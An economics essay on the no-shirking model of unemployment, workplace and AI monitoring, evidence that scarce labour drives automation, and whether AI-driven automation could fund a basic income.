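In this model, the wage required to motivate effort rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero. Workers would not mind being dismissed if they could immediately get an identical job, so full employment and effort cannot coexist.

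Unemployment settles where firms can just afford the wage required to keep workers from shirking. If an hour of anyone's work is worth $25 to a firm and the benefit is $6, as Maria's was, the required wage is $25 when unemployment is about 4.1%. If the government raises the benefit by $2, unemployment rises to 4.7%, because workers have less to lose by being fired and only a longer search for work can make up for it. The unemployed would gladly work for $20, but a firm would expect them to shirk at that wage, and they can't credibly promise not to.

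A basic income cancels out of the no-shirking condition, because a dismissed worker keeps it. It changes the wage firms must pay only if having more money makes people less willing to do tiring work, as it did for Rosa. The effect is then large. For example, if the cost of effort rises from $4 to $5 an hour, the wage at 5% unemployment has to rise by $4.05, because the firm must cover the extra dollar and also offset the stronger temptation to shirk.

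Shapiro and Stiglitz thought this effect was significant mostly in lower-paid manual work, and did not claim that it was the main cause of unemployment. Their model assumes that workers either work properly or do nothing, which makes the threat of unemployment look more necessary than it is. *Sometimes it's Better to Just Let them Shirk*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, changes the model so that shirkers still get something done. If they get enough done, firms stop paying for effort and everyone shirks.

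### Watching instead of threatening

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of better monitoring. Catching a shirker in three months instead of a year cuts the required premium at 5% unemployment by more than half. In the $25 economy it brings unemployment down from 4.1% to 1%. So a firm that can see what its staff are doing depends much less on unemployment to discipline them. Workers gain in that economy because firms respond by hiring more people at the same wage, but if firms have no use for more people, they can pay less and keep the gain themselves.

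Employers now have many ways to monitor workers. In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research centre, cites a 2024 survey in which 69% of US workers reported some form of electronic monitoring and 37% said it tracked their productivity. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King has announced an AI assistant called Patty in cashiers' headsets that registers whether they say please and thank you.

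Whether all this raises *q* is less clear than the sales figures suggest. Scientific American quotes Daniel Ravid, who combined the results of studies covering more than 23,000 people and sees very little evidence that monitoring by itself improves performance. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, a randomised trial in an online labour market, also found that surveillance alone had little effect. Software catches what it can measure, and workers adjust to what it measures. Scientific American reports that truck drivers with electronic monitors broke the limits on daily driving hours less often but crashed more.

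In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found something similar on a small scale. They paid 208 people to write captions for photographs, with a bonus for the best, and told some that a graduate would judge them and others that ChatGPT would. Those told ChatGPT would judge them wrote longer captions in less time, but for a given length their captions were worse by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text. The AI appeals to employers because it is cheaper. Grading everything cost $11.67 with the AI and $6,480 with three graduate students. The experiment ran in late 2024 with a model that is now old, and a better model might reward length less.

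VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring* describes an experiment at a Chinese car factory that randomly varied signing bonuses and supervision among new hires. One extra visit a week from an outside monitor improved the quality of their work, as judged by their managers, but more of them quit. The no-shirking condition leaves this out because workers in the model don't mind being watched. Real workers do mind, but they can act on that only if they have somewhere else to go. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, that employers tend to try the most intrusive tools first on workers with the least power in the labour market. Monitoring can replace some of the discipline that unemployment provides, but employers may also find it easier to impose where unemployment is high.

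Shapiro and Stiglitz also worried that firms may monitor workers too much. Each firm takes the unemployment rate as given when it decides how many supervisors to hire. In one version of their model, workers and owners are the same people, and they would be better off with fewer supervisors and slightly more unemployment. This odd result is a reminder that the model puts no value on having a job beyond the pay.

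### Other things a worker could lose

The most damaging theoretical objection is that a firm could ask for a deposit. A new worker would hand over, say, $8,000, get it back when she leaves, and lose it if the firm catches her shirking. The risk of losing the deposit would discourage her from shirking, so the firm wouldn't have to pay a wage premium and nobody would have to be unemployed.

Shapiro and Stiglitz replied that many workers do not have the money for a deposit, and that a firm holding one would be tempted to accuse honest workers of shirking. Deposits are rare enough that, as Akerlof and Katz noted, it made the newspapers in 1986 when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for their course. The reply about money implies that unemployment is needed for discipline partly because workers own so little. Shapiro and Stiglitz noted in a footnote that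 if everyone inherited a large sum, everyone could post a deposit.

A subtler version uses pay that rises with age. The firm underpays people when they are young and overpays them later, so a dismissed worker loses the better-paid years. Akerlof and Katz were willing to assume that firms keep such promises, since many American firms had raised the pensions of retired staff when they had no legal duty to. But they found that a new worker has no held-back pay to lose. If the firm holds back $2 an hour, a full-time worker takes two years to build up the $8,000 that would keep her honest, and until then the threat of dismissal is too weak to stop her shirking. In most of the cases they worked through, it was cheaper for the firm to pay a premium from the start. Rising pay could be enough, though, where people grow more productive just by staying in the job.

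Other critics doubt that people are like this at all. They think workers do a decent job for an employer who treats them decently, and resent one who spies on them. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain point. In the Chinese factory, the signing bonus made people less likely to quit. It also led them to work longer hours, which the researchers interpreted as returning a favour, but it did not improve the quality of their work. Almog and colleagues also cite a study of call centres whose results fitted a "rational cheater", who slacks when he can get away with it. Both motives are probably real, and a firm that cannot tell the two sorts of worker apart may have to treat everyone as a cheater.

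If workers' goodwill matters, it may matter less under an AI manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people made iron pickaxes in Minecraft while a manager watched and set their pay after each attempt. The AI manager rated them more harshly than human managers did and cut their pay by 40%, but they reported no less motivation and no more unfairness. These were ten-minute tasks in a video game, so the result may not hold for long-term jobs.

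The objection that changes the theory most is that the threat of a worse job can also discipline workers. More than half of what Maria stood to lose came from the prospect of a worse next job, not from the wait to find it. *Contracts, Wage Differentials and Involuntary Unemployment* (Ray 2024, first written in 1989) treats unemployment as the lowest rung of a ladder of jobs. On Indian farms of the kind that inspired the model, a permanent farmhand who shirks can drop into casual day labour for good, which frightens him even if day labour is always available. On this account, employers need inequality between jobs that similar people could do.

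Ray's model still has unemployment because he assumes that people can look for a good job only while out of work, and that a new employer cannot tell who has been sacked before. If either assumption is dropped, full employment becomes possible. In real labour markets, people do search while employed, and employers can check references. Shapiro and Stiglitz accepted much of this. They agreed that moving costs, lost skills and a bad reputation all make dismissal hurt, and they expected unemployment to matter most as discipline for workers who have little to lose in these ways.

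The claim that capitalism cannot run without unemployment is too strong. Where employers cannot easily see how hard people work, they need workers to lose something if they are dismissed, and unemployment is one way to ensure that.

### Workers and machines at the same price

Firms don't have to pay a premium to keep a floor-cleaning machine from slacking. This gives machines an advantage over people that is unrelated to how well either does the work. Suppose a machine could do any job in the $25 economy for the equivalent of $15 an hour. A cleaner with an unemployment benefit of $6, whose effort costs her $4, would be better off working at any wage above $10. But at 4.1% unemployment, firms have to pay her $25 to be sure that she makes an effort, so they buy the machine.

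As more firms do this, unemployment rises, and so does the fear of dismissal. The wage needed to keep people working hard falls until it reaches $15, at 12.5% unemployment. If the machines cost $12 an hour, the wage has to fall to $12, which takes 33% unemployment. If they cost less than $10.80, firms employ nobody, even though people would still work for less than that. Shapiro and Stiglitz described the general pattern that when employers want fewer workers, wages cannot fall far enough to make up for it. The machines also lower the wages of the workers who remain, as in Marx's example of the farmers.

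Better monitoring slows this down. If firms catch shirkers in three months, people can compete with the $15 machine when unemployment is 3%, rather than only when it reaches 12.5%. The headsets and cameras that workers resent may keep some of them in work for longer. The example makes the harsh assumptions that machines can do everything and that nobody thinks of new jobs worth more than $15.

Where people and machines work side by side, automation can instead make it more expensive to keep workers from slacking. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a firm that replaces some members of a team with AI. The AI does its part whether or not the person before it did theirs, so one person's slacking is less likely to make the project fail, and people are more tempted to slack. The firm has to pay most of the remaining people more, so it may use less AI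 than it could.

Kalecki argued that business leaders oppose full employment partly because it weakens the threat of dismissal, which keeps workers disciplined. That reason would disappear if automation left firms with no staff. The principle that people must earn their bread in sweat would remain, since it was never about output. Applying it in an economy where firms no longer hire would deny an income to people who are willing to work for one.

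## The view that scarce labour, not plentiful labour, drives automation

Marx cited English farmers who bought machinery when wages rose as an example of how employers recreate a surplus of workers. The example also suggests that the farmers had little reason to buy machines while labour was cheap. On this view, pressure to work slows automation because it keeps firms supplied with people who cost less than machines.

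In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the English economist John Hicks wrote that when labour becomes more expensive relative to the other things a firm uses, the change is "itself a spur to invention", and to invention that saves labour. The historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same reasoning in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) to explain why American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones, although Britain had industrialised first. American workers were scarce and expensive, partly because they could leave to farm, and this gave factory owners a reason to buy machines. Available land had also allowed Thomas Peel's servants to leave him.

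Cheap labour could also make people give up a machine they already had. Chinese spinners in the fourteenth century used a sophisticated wheel for hemp, which later generations abandoned and never adapted to cotton. The historian Mark Elvin attributed this largely to cheap and abundant labour (cited in Acemoglu 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*).

### What a machine has to beat

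Rosa's employer could replace her with a machine for the equivalent of $14 an hour. Suppose the machine costs $40,000 and lasts five years, so it loses $8,000 in value each year. The firm has an average of $20,000 tied up in it, which costs $2,000 a year at 10% interest. Power, repairs and somebody to empty the tank cost another $6,800 a year. The machine cleans as much in an hour as Rosa does and runs for 1,200 hours a year, so the total of $16,800 a year comes to $14 an hour.

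| | Cleaner paid $12 an hour | Cleaner paid $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved in a year | $14,400 | $18,000 |
| Cost of the machine in a year | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Gain from buying it | −$2,400 | +$1,200 |

In *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), a firm replaces a worker with a machine when *W* ÷ *A* > *P*, where *W* is the wage, *A* is the worker's hourly output divided by the machine's, and *P* is the price of an hour of the machine's work. If Rosa cleaned a quarter more per hour than a machine priced at $14 an hour, the firm would keep her until her wage passed $17.50.

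The machine's hourly cost depends on the firm's interest rate and how many hours it uses the machine, as well as the purchase price. If the firm had to borrow at 30%, the machine would cost $17.33 an hour, and the firm would keep a cleaner paid $15. In a building that needs only 600 hours of cleaning a year, the same machine would cost up to $28 an hour. So a given rise in wages should lead large firms with low interest rates to automate first, and may not lead small or poor firms to automate at all.

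### Was labour expensive in industrial Britain?

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame and carding machine greatly reduced the labour needed to make cotton yarn. British manufacturers adopted them quickly, but those in France and India did not. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that this was because British wages were high compared with the price of a machine. He estimates that a jenny earned its owner a return of about 38% a year in Britain and 2.5% in France, and lost money in India.

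Jane Humphries objected that Allen had relied too much on men's wages, when women and children did the spinning. She and Benjamin Schneider gathered records of spinners' pay going back to the sixteenth century and reported in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019) that the work was badly paid, and that pay had not risen much before the new machines arrived. Judy Stephenson also questioned the usual figures for men's wages in London's building trades, which came from what contractors billed their customers. She found that the contractors kept part of the money. Her 2018 estimate was that the men received 20% to 30% less than historians had thought.

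Low pay alone doesn't refute Allen's argument, which depends on the wage divided by the work done. A badly paid spinner who works slowly can still make expensive yarn, and French spinners may have been even cheaper than British ones. But if British spinners earned as little as Humphries and Schneider found, a jenny saved its owner less than Allen supposed, and something else must explain part of the British enthusiasm for it. I put more weight on cases where a region suddenly lost its cheap workers, because they allow a much cleaner comparison.

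### When scarcity discourages machines

Scarce workers do not always make new technology more attractive. Acemoglu worked out when they do. Let *G*(*L*, *θ*) be what an economy with *L* workers produces when its technology has reached level *θ*, and *C*(*θ*) the cost of developing technology to that level. In his main model a company develops technology and sells it to the others, and it pushes *θ* up until one more step adds only as much as it costs:

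∂*G*/∂*θ* = *C*′(*θ*)

If some workers leave, the left side rises when technology can do the same tasks as workers, so the company develops the technology further. It falls when workers make the technology useful, so the company stops sooner. Acemoglu calls technology "strongly labor saving" when an advance lowers what one more worker adds to output, and "strongly labor complementary" when it raises it. Labour scarcity encourages new technology in the first case and discourages it in the second.

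If a farm has 100 rows of vegetables and each of its 16 workers can pick five rows before the crop spoils, they pick 80 rows. A harvester that can pick 60 rows would add only the remaining 20. If eight workers leave, the others pick 40 rows and the harvester adds 60. Better knives that let each worker pick six rows instead of five would add 16 rows with 16 workers, but only eight rows with eight workers. Losing half the workers therefore gives the farmer three times as much reason to buy the harvester and half as much to buy the knives.

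Acemoglu pointed out that most standard models of economic growth assume that new technology raises the marginal product of labour, and he thought the long rise in wages made this the more natural assumption. But past inventions could have raised wages even if the machines that firms are now considering replace people. Scarce labour also cuts profits, which discourages investment of every kind. Habakkuk and Allen may therefore be right about the nineteenth century even if scarce labour does not always encourage automation.

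Buying a machine because labour has become scarce is not always progress. A firm that buys a $14 machine because cleaners now cost $15 was better off when cleaners cost $12. Acemoglu argues that scarcity makes an economy more productive only if the new machines bring benefits that their buyers don't take into account, such as know-how that other firms can copy.

### The flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White cotton planters in the region depended on black labourers and sharecroppers, whom they kept from leaving partly by law and violence. It was illegal to hire away another planter's workers, or to be jobless and homeless. Tractors and other machines for planting and cultivation already existed, but Southern planters hardly used them.

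Local planters ran many of the refugee camps. Guards whipped people who tried to escape, and planters could ask the Red Cross to send "their" workers back. Many black families went north anyway.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. It compares counties in the same state that had similar records before the 1927 Mississippi flood but had different shares of their land flooded. By 1930, the black share of the population had fallen 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. The value of farm machinery had changed at similar rates in flooded and other counties before the flood, but by 1940 it was 46% to 81% higher in flooded counties, depending on which other differences between counties the study controlled for.

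Flooded planters also had to replace ruined equipment, which could produce a similar result. But then investment would have jumped at once, and the other counties would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Instead the gap opened slowly and kept widening. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no comparable change in unflooded counties near other big Southern rivers.

Total population in the flooded counties barely changed, because white people moved in. The planters therefore did not run out of workers, but they lost the ones they could pay least, and they mechanised. They did not welcome the change. Land values showed no immediate jump, and profits at one of the largest plantation companies did not rise. The planters had kept labour cheap by force, much as Caribbean sugar planters did, and that cheap labour had held back the use of tractors.

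### Tomatoes and asparagus

From 1942 to 1964, Mexican farm workers known as braceros came to the United States on seasonal contracts, almost half a million a year at the programme's height. The government ended the programme on the last day of 1964 to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether ending it had this effect by comparing states by the Mexican share of their seasonal farm labour in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas, and zero in many others.

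The researchers calculated that losing braceros who made up 30% of the workforce would have raised wages by about 12% if farmers had kept the same methods and equipment, and by about 3% if they could add equipment but not change methods. Wages in the states that had relied on braceros actually rose no faster than elsewhere, and farms there did not hire more Americans.

Mechanical tomato harvesters had been on the market since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what a worker could harvest, but few California growers wanted them while they had braceros. They adopted the machines almost immediately after the bracero programme ended in 1964, while growers in Ohio, where the end of the programme made no difference, did not. The availability of the harvester was probably not why the programme ended, since representatives from the states that used braceros kept voting for the programme in Congress.

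No such machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. Clemens and colleagues tracked six such crops. In states that had used braceros, output of five of them fell sharply and stayed down relative to states that had not.

This case suggests that when scarce labour speeds up automation, it may not raise pay by much. Once the harvester was available, growers had no reason to pay people much more than it would cost to use the machine instead, so tomato pickers lost much of the bargaining power that scarcity should have given them. Because the harvester already existed, the case shows scarcity speeding up the adoption of a machine, whereas Hicks was writing about invention.

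### Ageing workforces

Ageing provides some evidence that scarce labour encourages automation. Younger and middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, so they become scarcer as the workforce ages, even if its total size stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, and compared it with the growth in countries' use of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. A ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio was associated with an additional 1.6 robots per thousand workers, when the average increase was three. Ageing accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

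In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. By one estimate, the United States would have closed half the gap with Germany if it had had Germany's demography. In line with Hicks's prediction, countries that aged faster also patented and exported more automation technology, but not more of other kinds, such as computers.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways. One problem is that robots might attract or repel migrants and so change the age structure. To guard against this, Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from past birth rates and found a similar pattern. Their result covers factories but not services, where most of the necessary jobs are.

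### Minimum wages, migrants and AI

A minimum wage makes labour more expensive by law. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues, uses US census records from 1992 to 2021 to study how manufacturers respond to it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, the data cover about 240,000 firms, and the researchers counted a firm as a robot user once it imported robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. They compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. A 10% rise in the minimum wage was associated with an 8.4% rise in robot adoption.

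The 8.4% increase is relative to the usual rate at which firms buy robots. If one firm in a hundred would have bought robots anyway, the higher minimum wage adds about one more firm in every 1,200. The researchers did not measure what happened to the workers.

Danish firms adopted fewer robots when labour became easier to get. *Robots and Immigration*, which covers 1995 to 2019, found this in places with a growing share of non-Western immigrants. The researchers thought that low-skilled migrants of prime working age were especially good substitutes for robots. In Germany, Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) found in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* that firms with vacancies they could not fill were more likely to adopt AI.

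Labour shortages can also move workers from machines back to manual jobs. Korean manufacturers that suddenly lost their supply of guest workers kept up production by moving Korean staff, including some machine operators and supervisors, down into manual jobs, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Economic Consequences of a Low-Skilled Immigration Sudden Stop* (2026), a column by the researchers who studied the firms. The firms did not hire local people to replace the guest workers.

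### When the machine is cheaper than any wage

Low wages delay automation only until a machine can do the work for less. Suppose people in a town will work for $6 an hour and a machine does the same job for $14 an hour. If the machine's hourly cost falls by 10% a year, low pay delays automation by about eight years.

AI is getting cheaper far faster than that. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites estimates by Anton Korinek and a co-author that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000%. If those estimates are right, 2.4 times the spending bought 21 times the output, so a unit of output cost about a ninth of what it had a year earlier. At that rate, the $14 machine would become cheaper than the $6 wage in less than five months.

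AI may displace workers even when it is no cheaper than they are. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points. No firm dismissed anyone in that case, but AI took openings that people would have filled. Cheaper AI displaced fewer people because it led firms to expand. How far firms expand depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which a modeller has to assume.

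A robot that can lift a patient or scrub behind a radiator needs motors, arms and batteries as well as software, and the prices of those parts fall much more slowly than the price of software. Low pay may therefore protect a hospital cleaner's job for years but a bookkeeper's for only months. If the bookkeeper then applies for cleaning work, more people compete for it, and the resulting fall in wages can delay the cleaning robot further.

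A market economy could go on needing people who have to work partly because their willingness to do necessary jobs weakens the incentive to automate those jobs. An unconditional income would counter this by raising the pay people want, especially for unpleasant work, where a machine would be most welcome.

None of the evidence directly tests whether a basic income would lead firms to automate. The flood, the end of the bracero programme and ageing all reduced the number of workers, and a minimum wage sets a legal floor on pay. A basic income would not remove workers, and it would make firms pay more only if enough workers held out for it. Where a machine is nearly worth buying, a modest rise in pay might be enough to make firms buy it. Where no machine exists, as with asparagus in 1965, people would have to pay more for the work or do with less of it until somebody invented one.

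## The view that automating necessary jobs makes the pressure unnecessary

Townsend defended hunger on the ground that somebody had to do the servile and sordid jobs. If that is the only justification for making people work, it no longer holds once machines do those jobs. Many people who want a basic income for an automated economy reason this way, and the idea is more than two thousand years old.

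### Shuttles that weave by themselves

Aristotle, in *Politics*, called a slave a living tool. He then imagined tools that worked on command, like the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

Aristotle did not mean this as a case against slavery, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature, a defence that no machine could undermine. He also thought of slaves more as household servants than as makers of goods. In his account, a shuttle produces cloth, whereas a slave helps the master to live, much as a bed or a garment does. Slaves' work in this sense is similar to washing, dressing and feeding people, which machines still do badly in 2026.

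Oscar Wilde applied the idea to wage workers in *The Soul of Man* (1900), an essay first published in 1891. He wrote that people without property do work they hate because a "Tyranny of want" forces them to, and that nobody should force anyone to work. But he agreed with the Greeks that culture needs someone to do the ugly jobs, so he proposed enslaving machines to mine coal, clean the streets and run messages on wet days. He thought machines would serve people only "under proper conditions", by which he meant socialism, and that they competed with workers while property remained private.

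John Maynard Keynes expected technical progress to remove most necessary work without a revolution. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people might soon farm, mine and manufacture with a quarter of the human effort. He thought the hard problem by 2030 would be how to fill the free time. He suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because he thought most people would be unhappy with nothing to do. Unlike Townsend, who feared that nobody would want the jobs, Keynes feared that there would be too few to go round.

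The argument shows that the pressure to work would no longer serve its old purpose, but not that the pressure would go away. A cleaner who loses her job to a machine needs money as much as before and has fewer ways to earn it. People who hold this view today therefore also propose an income that does not depend on work.

### What the heads of AI companies propose

Elon Musk, whose companies build robots and AI models, makes the strongest version of this claim. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as predicting that working will be "optional" within 20 years, and perhaps within 10 or 15. Musk also predicts that there will be no poverty and no need to save, because everyone will have a "universal high income". The term implies more than a basic income but doesn't specify who would pay for it.

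Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects that powerful AI could bring both very fast growth and very great inequality, so the difficulty would be sharing the gains rather than encouraging growth. He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous", and would first try to slow it with wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for firms that keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term income for a significant fraction of the workforce. This could be a basic income funded by taxes on the companies concerned or by a higher tax on capital gains. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework ties the type of support to the unemployment rate. It prioritises more generous unemployment insurance at 10% unemployment, and lists basic income as one possibility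 if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

Musk describes a future in which people can refuse a job, whereas Amodei wants to look after people who cannot find one. Until unemployment became extreme, Amodei's plan would do little for a hospital cleaner who hates her job and can't afford to leave it.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has changed his mind about the form of the payment. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that in July 2025 he was still "kind of excited" about basic income. By May 2026, Knight reports, he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone were enough, and wanted citizens to own a stake in AI through a public wealth fund or a personal allotment of computing power. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). None of this commits anyone to pay, and the companies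 gain if the public believes that an income will follow the job losses.

### When fewer people work

Automation does make it cheaper for a society to let people stop working. Suppose an economy produces $90,000 a year for each person, and the government gives everyone $15,000 a year, funded by a flat tax of 16.7% on all income. Now suppose the payment leads people to work 10% less.

How much output falls when people work less depends on the labour share, because in a competitive market wages roughly equal what workers add. If workers receive 60% of national income, cutting their hours by a tenth reduces output by about a tenth of 60%, or 6%. If machines do most of the work and the labour share is 10%, the same cut reduces output by about 1%.

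| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person before | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Tax rate before | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Output per person when people work 10% less | $84,600 | $89,100 |
| Tax rate when people work 10% less | 17.7% | 16.8% |

One extra percentage point of tax is not much even at a labour share of 60%. The two economies differ more in what the government can tax. In the town with a hundred cleaners, a tax on wages forced the hospital to pay its cleaners much more. A government can avoid this by taxing only the owners of capital, but at a labour share of 60% they receive $36,000 per person, so raising $15,000 per person takes a 41.7% tax. At a labour share of 10% they receive $81,000, and the rate falls to 18.5%. Owners may respond to either tax by investing less or moving abroad, but the lower rate gives them less reason to.

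### The last human task

The reassuring figures assume that machines can replace the people who stop working, but they might not be able to. In the economy with the 10% labour share, let *h* be the hours people work as a fraction of what they worked before. If machines can fully replace workers, output is $90,000 × (0.9 + 0.1*h*). If machines can replace them only with difficulty, output might be $90,000 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ *h*). If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of human work, output is $90,000 × *h*.

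| Can machines take over from people who stop? | Output and tax rate, 10% fewer hours | Output and tax rate, 90% fewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $89,100 (16.8%) | $81,900 (18.3%) |
| Only with difficulty | $89,000 (16.9%) | $47,400 (31.7%) |
| No | $81,000 (18.5%) | $9,000 (impossible) |

A 10% cut in hours does almost the same damage in the first two cases, so a low labour share is good evidence that society can withstand a small withdrawal from work. It is much weaker evidence that society can withstand a large one. In the middle case, when people work only a tenth of their former hours, the labour share rises from 10% to 53% because the few remaining workers are very valuable. In the last case, the payment costs more than the whole economy produces.

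Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, calls the type of work that causes this trouble a *bottleneck*. Output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of this work or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, and maintaining roads and machinery. Work is *accessory* if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that crafts, live performance and fine dining may be accessory.

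Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. From this he shows that the economy automates every bottleneck. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and the gain from putting some computing power there would become too large to pass up. After that, output is a simple sum:

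*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *P*)

Suppose an economy has 900 units of computing power, and reproducing everything that people do would take another 100. If half the people stop working, the economy loses the equivalent of 50 of its 1,000 units, and output falls by 5%. Once its computing power has grown to 99,900 units, the same walkout would reduce output by 0.05%, and Restrepo writes that "no one would notice".

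In this economy a worker earns the value of the computing power she saves, which does not grow, so the labour share falls towards zero. Total wages still end up higher than before AI. Restrepo argues that this is because people could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to earn there. He notes that this argument fails if AI uses up something scarce that workers also need.

People who do bottleneck work that AI can't yet do are in a strong position. If computing power is plentiful and automation is held back by the need to work out how to do each job, Restrepo expects some wages to drop suddenly and others to soar, depending on whose job AI masters last. A basic income could do serious damage if it led many of the people with soaring wages to stop working.

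Some necessary jobs are not bottlenecks in Restrepo's sense. He thinks care work may stay with people, because imitating human warmth may take an enormous amount of computing power. He counts this work as accessory, meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without it, but a frail old man still needs a bath. Automating every bottleneck would therefore make a basic income affordable without ensuring that every necessary job gets done, and someone would still have to pay carers enough to do the work.

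With so much machine income, society could afford to pay more for the jobs that remain. Suppose income is $90,000 per person, the labour share is 10%, machines can do none of the remaining jobs, and people with a basic income will do them only for double the pay. Wages then rise from $9,000 to $18,000 per person, and the owners' income falls from $81,000 to $72,000. A basic income of $15,000 takes 21% of that, which leaves the owners $57,000. Someone will still bathe the old man, provided that he or the government has the money to pay for it.

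### How capable would AI have to be?

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, tried to calculate when AI could pay for a basic income. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, considers a payment of 11% of US national income, or $12,000 a year for each adult, with no new taxes and no new kinds of job. He measures AI's capability by how productive it is compared with existing automation. The payment is affordable when:

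*B* = *Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *R*

*B* is the payment as a share of national income, *Θ* is the government's share of the income from automated work, *c* is the share of that income spent on running costs, and *R* is automated work's share of national income, which rises with AI capability. Nayebi sets *Θ* at 14.5%, the effective rate of federal corporate tax, and *c* at 60%. He finds that AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation to fund the payment. If the government took a third of the income, AI would have to be about 3.2 times as productive.

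The first of these results cannot be right. If the government takes 14.5% of the income from automated work and loses 60% of that to running costs, it keeps 5.8%. That would not pay for 11% even if automated work earned the whole of national income, because *R* would have to be 190%. With a one-third share, the government keeps 13.2%, and *R* must be 83%. Even with no running costs, *R* must be 76% at the present tax rate. These figures are slightly too pessimistic, since running costs are income to somebody and the government could tax that as well. But Nayebi's model shows that the government's share matters a great deal, not that better AI could fund a basic income at today's tax rates.

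The 83% is also hard to reach if, as Nayebi assumes, machines can do 42% of tasks and will never do the rest, such as hands-on care of the elderly and classroom teaching. He points out that as machines make some things cheaper, people spend a growing part of their income on the things that still need human work, so the machines' share of income levels off. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) go further in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If AI remains a tool that needs people to use it, they expect its share of income to shrink towards zero, however good it gets. If it can do every essential task unaided, the labour share collapses, and almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots.

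A basic income is therefore harder to fund if production still needs a task that only humans can do, because output falls further when people stop working and there is less machine income to tax. The same model implies that AI monopolies make a basic income easier to fund, because they have larger profits to tax, although their customers pay for those profits in higher prices.

### More shoes

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt doubts that automation would ever free people from work. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2020), she imagines a factory where 100 workers each stitch a shoe every 12 minutes, making 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour day. The owner can buy robots that stitch a shoe in six minutes and leave a worker six minutes of finishing. The robot stitches the next shoe while the worker finishes the last one, so output per worker doubles.

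The owner has three options. To compare them, suppose a pair sells for $50, all costs except labour come to $35 a pair with or without robots, and a worker earns $200 a day.

| | Workers | Hours a day | Pairs a day | Wages per pair | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 100 | 8 | 2,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Shorter day, same pay | 100 | 4 | 2,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Fewer workers | 50 | 8 | 2,000 | $5 | $20,000 |
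| More shoes | 100 | 8 | 4,000 | $5 | $40,000 |

The owner makes more shoes, and a kinder owner who cut the working day to four hours instead could not keep it there for long. Once every factory has robots, competition pushes the price down, say to $45. The factory with the four-hour day then makes no profit, and another small fall in the price closes it. A worker-owned cooperative would face the same problem. Nieswandt draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had developed a similar argument from Marx and wrote that capitalism "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". She concludes that only a law that binds every firm can turn higher productivity into free time.

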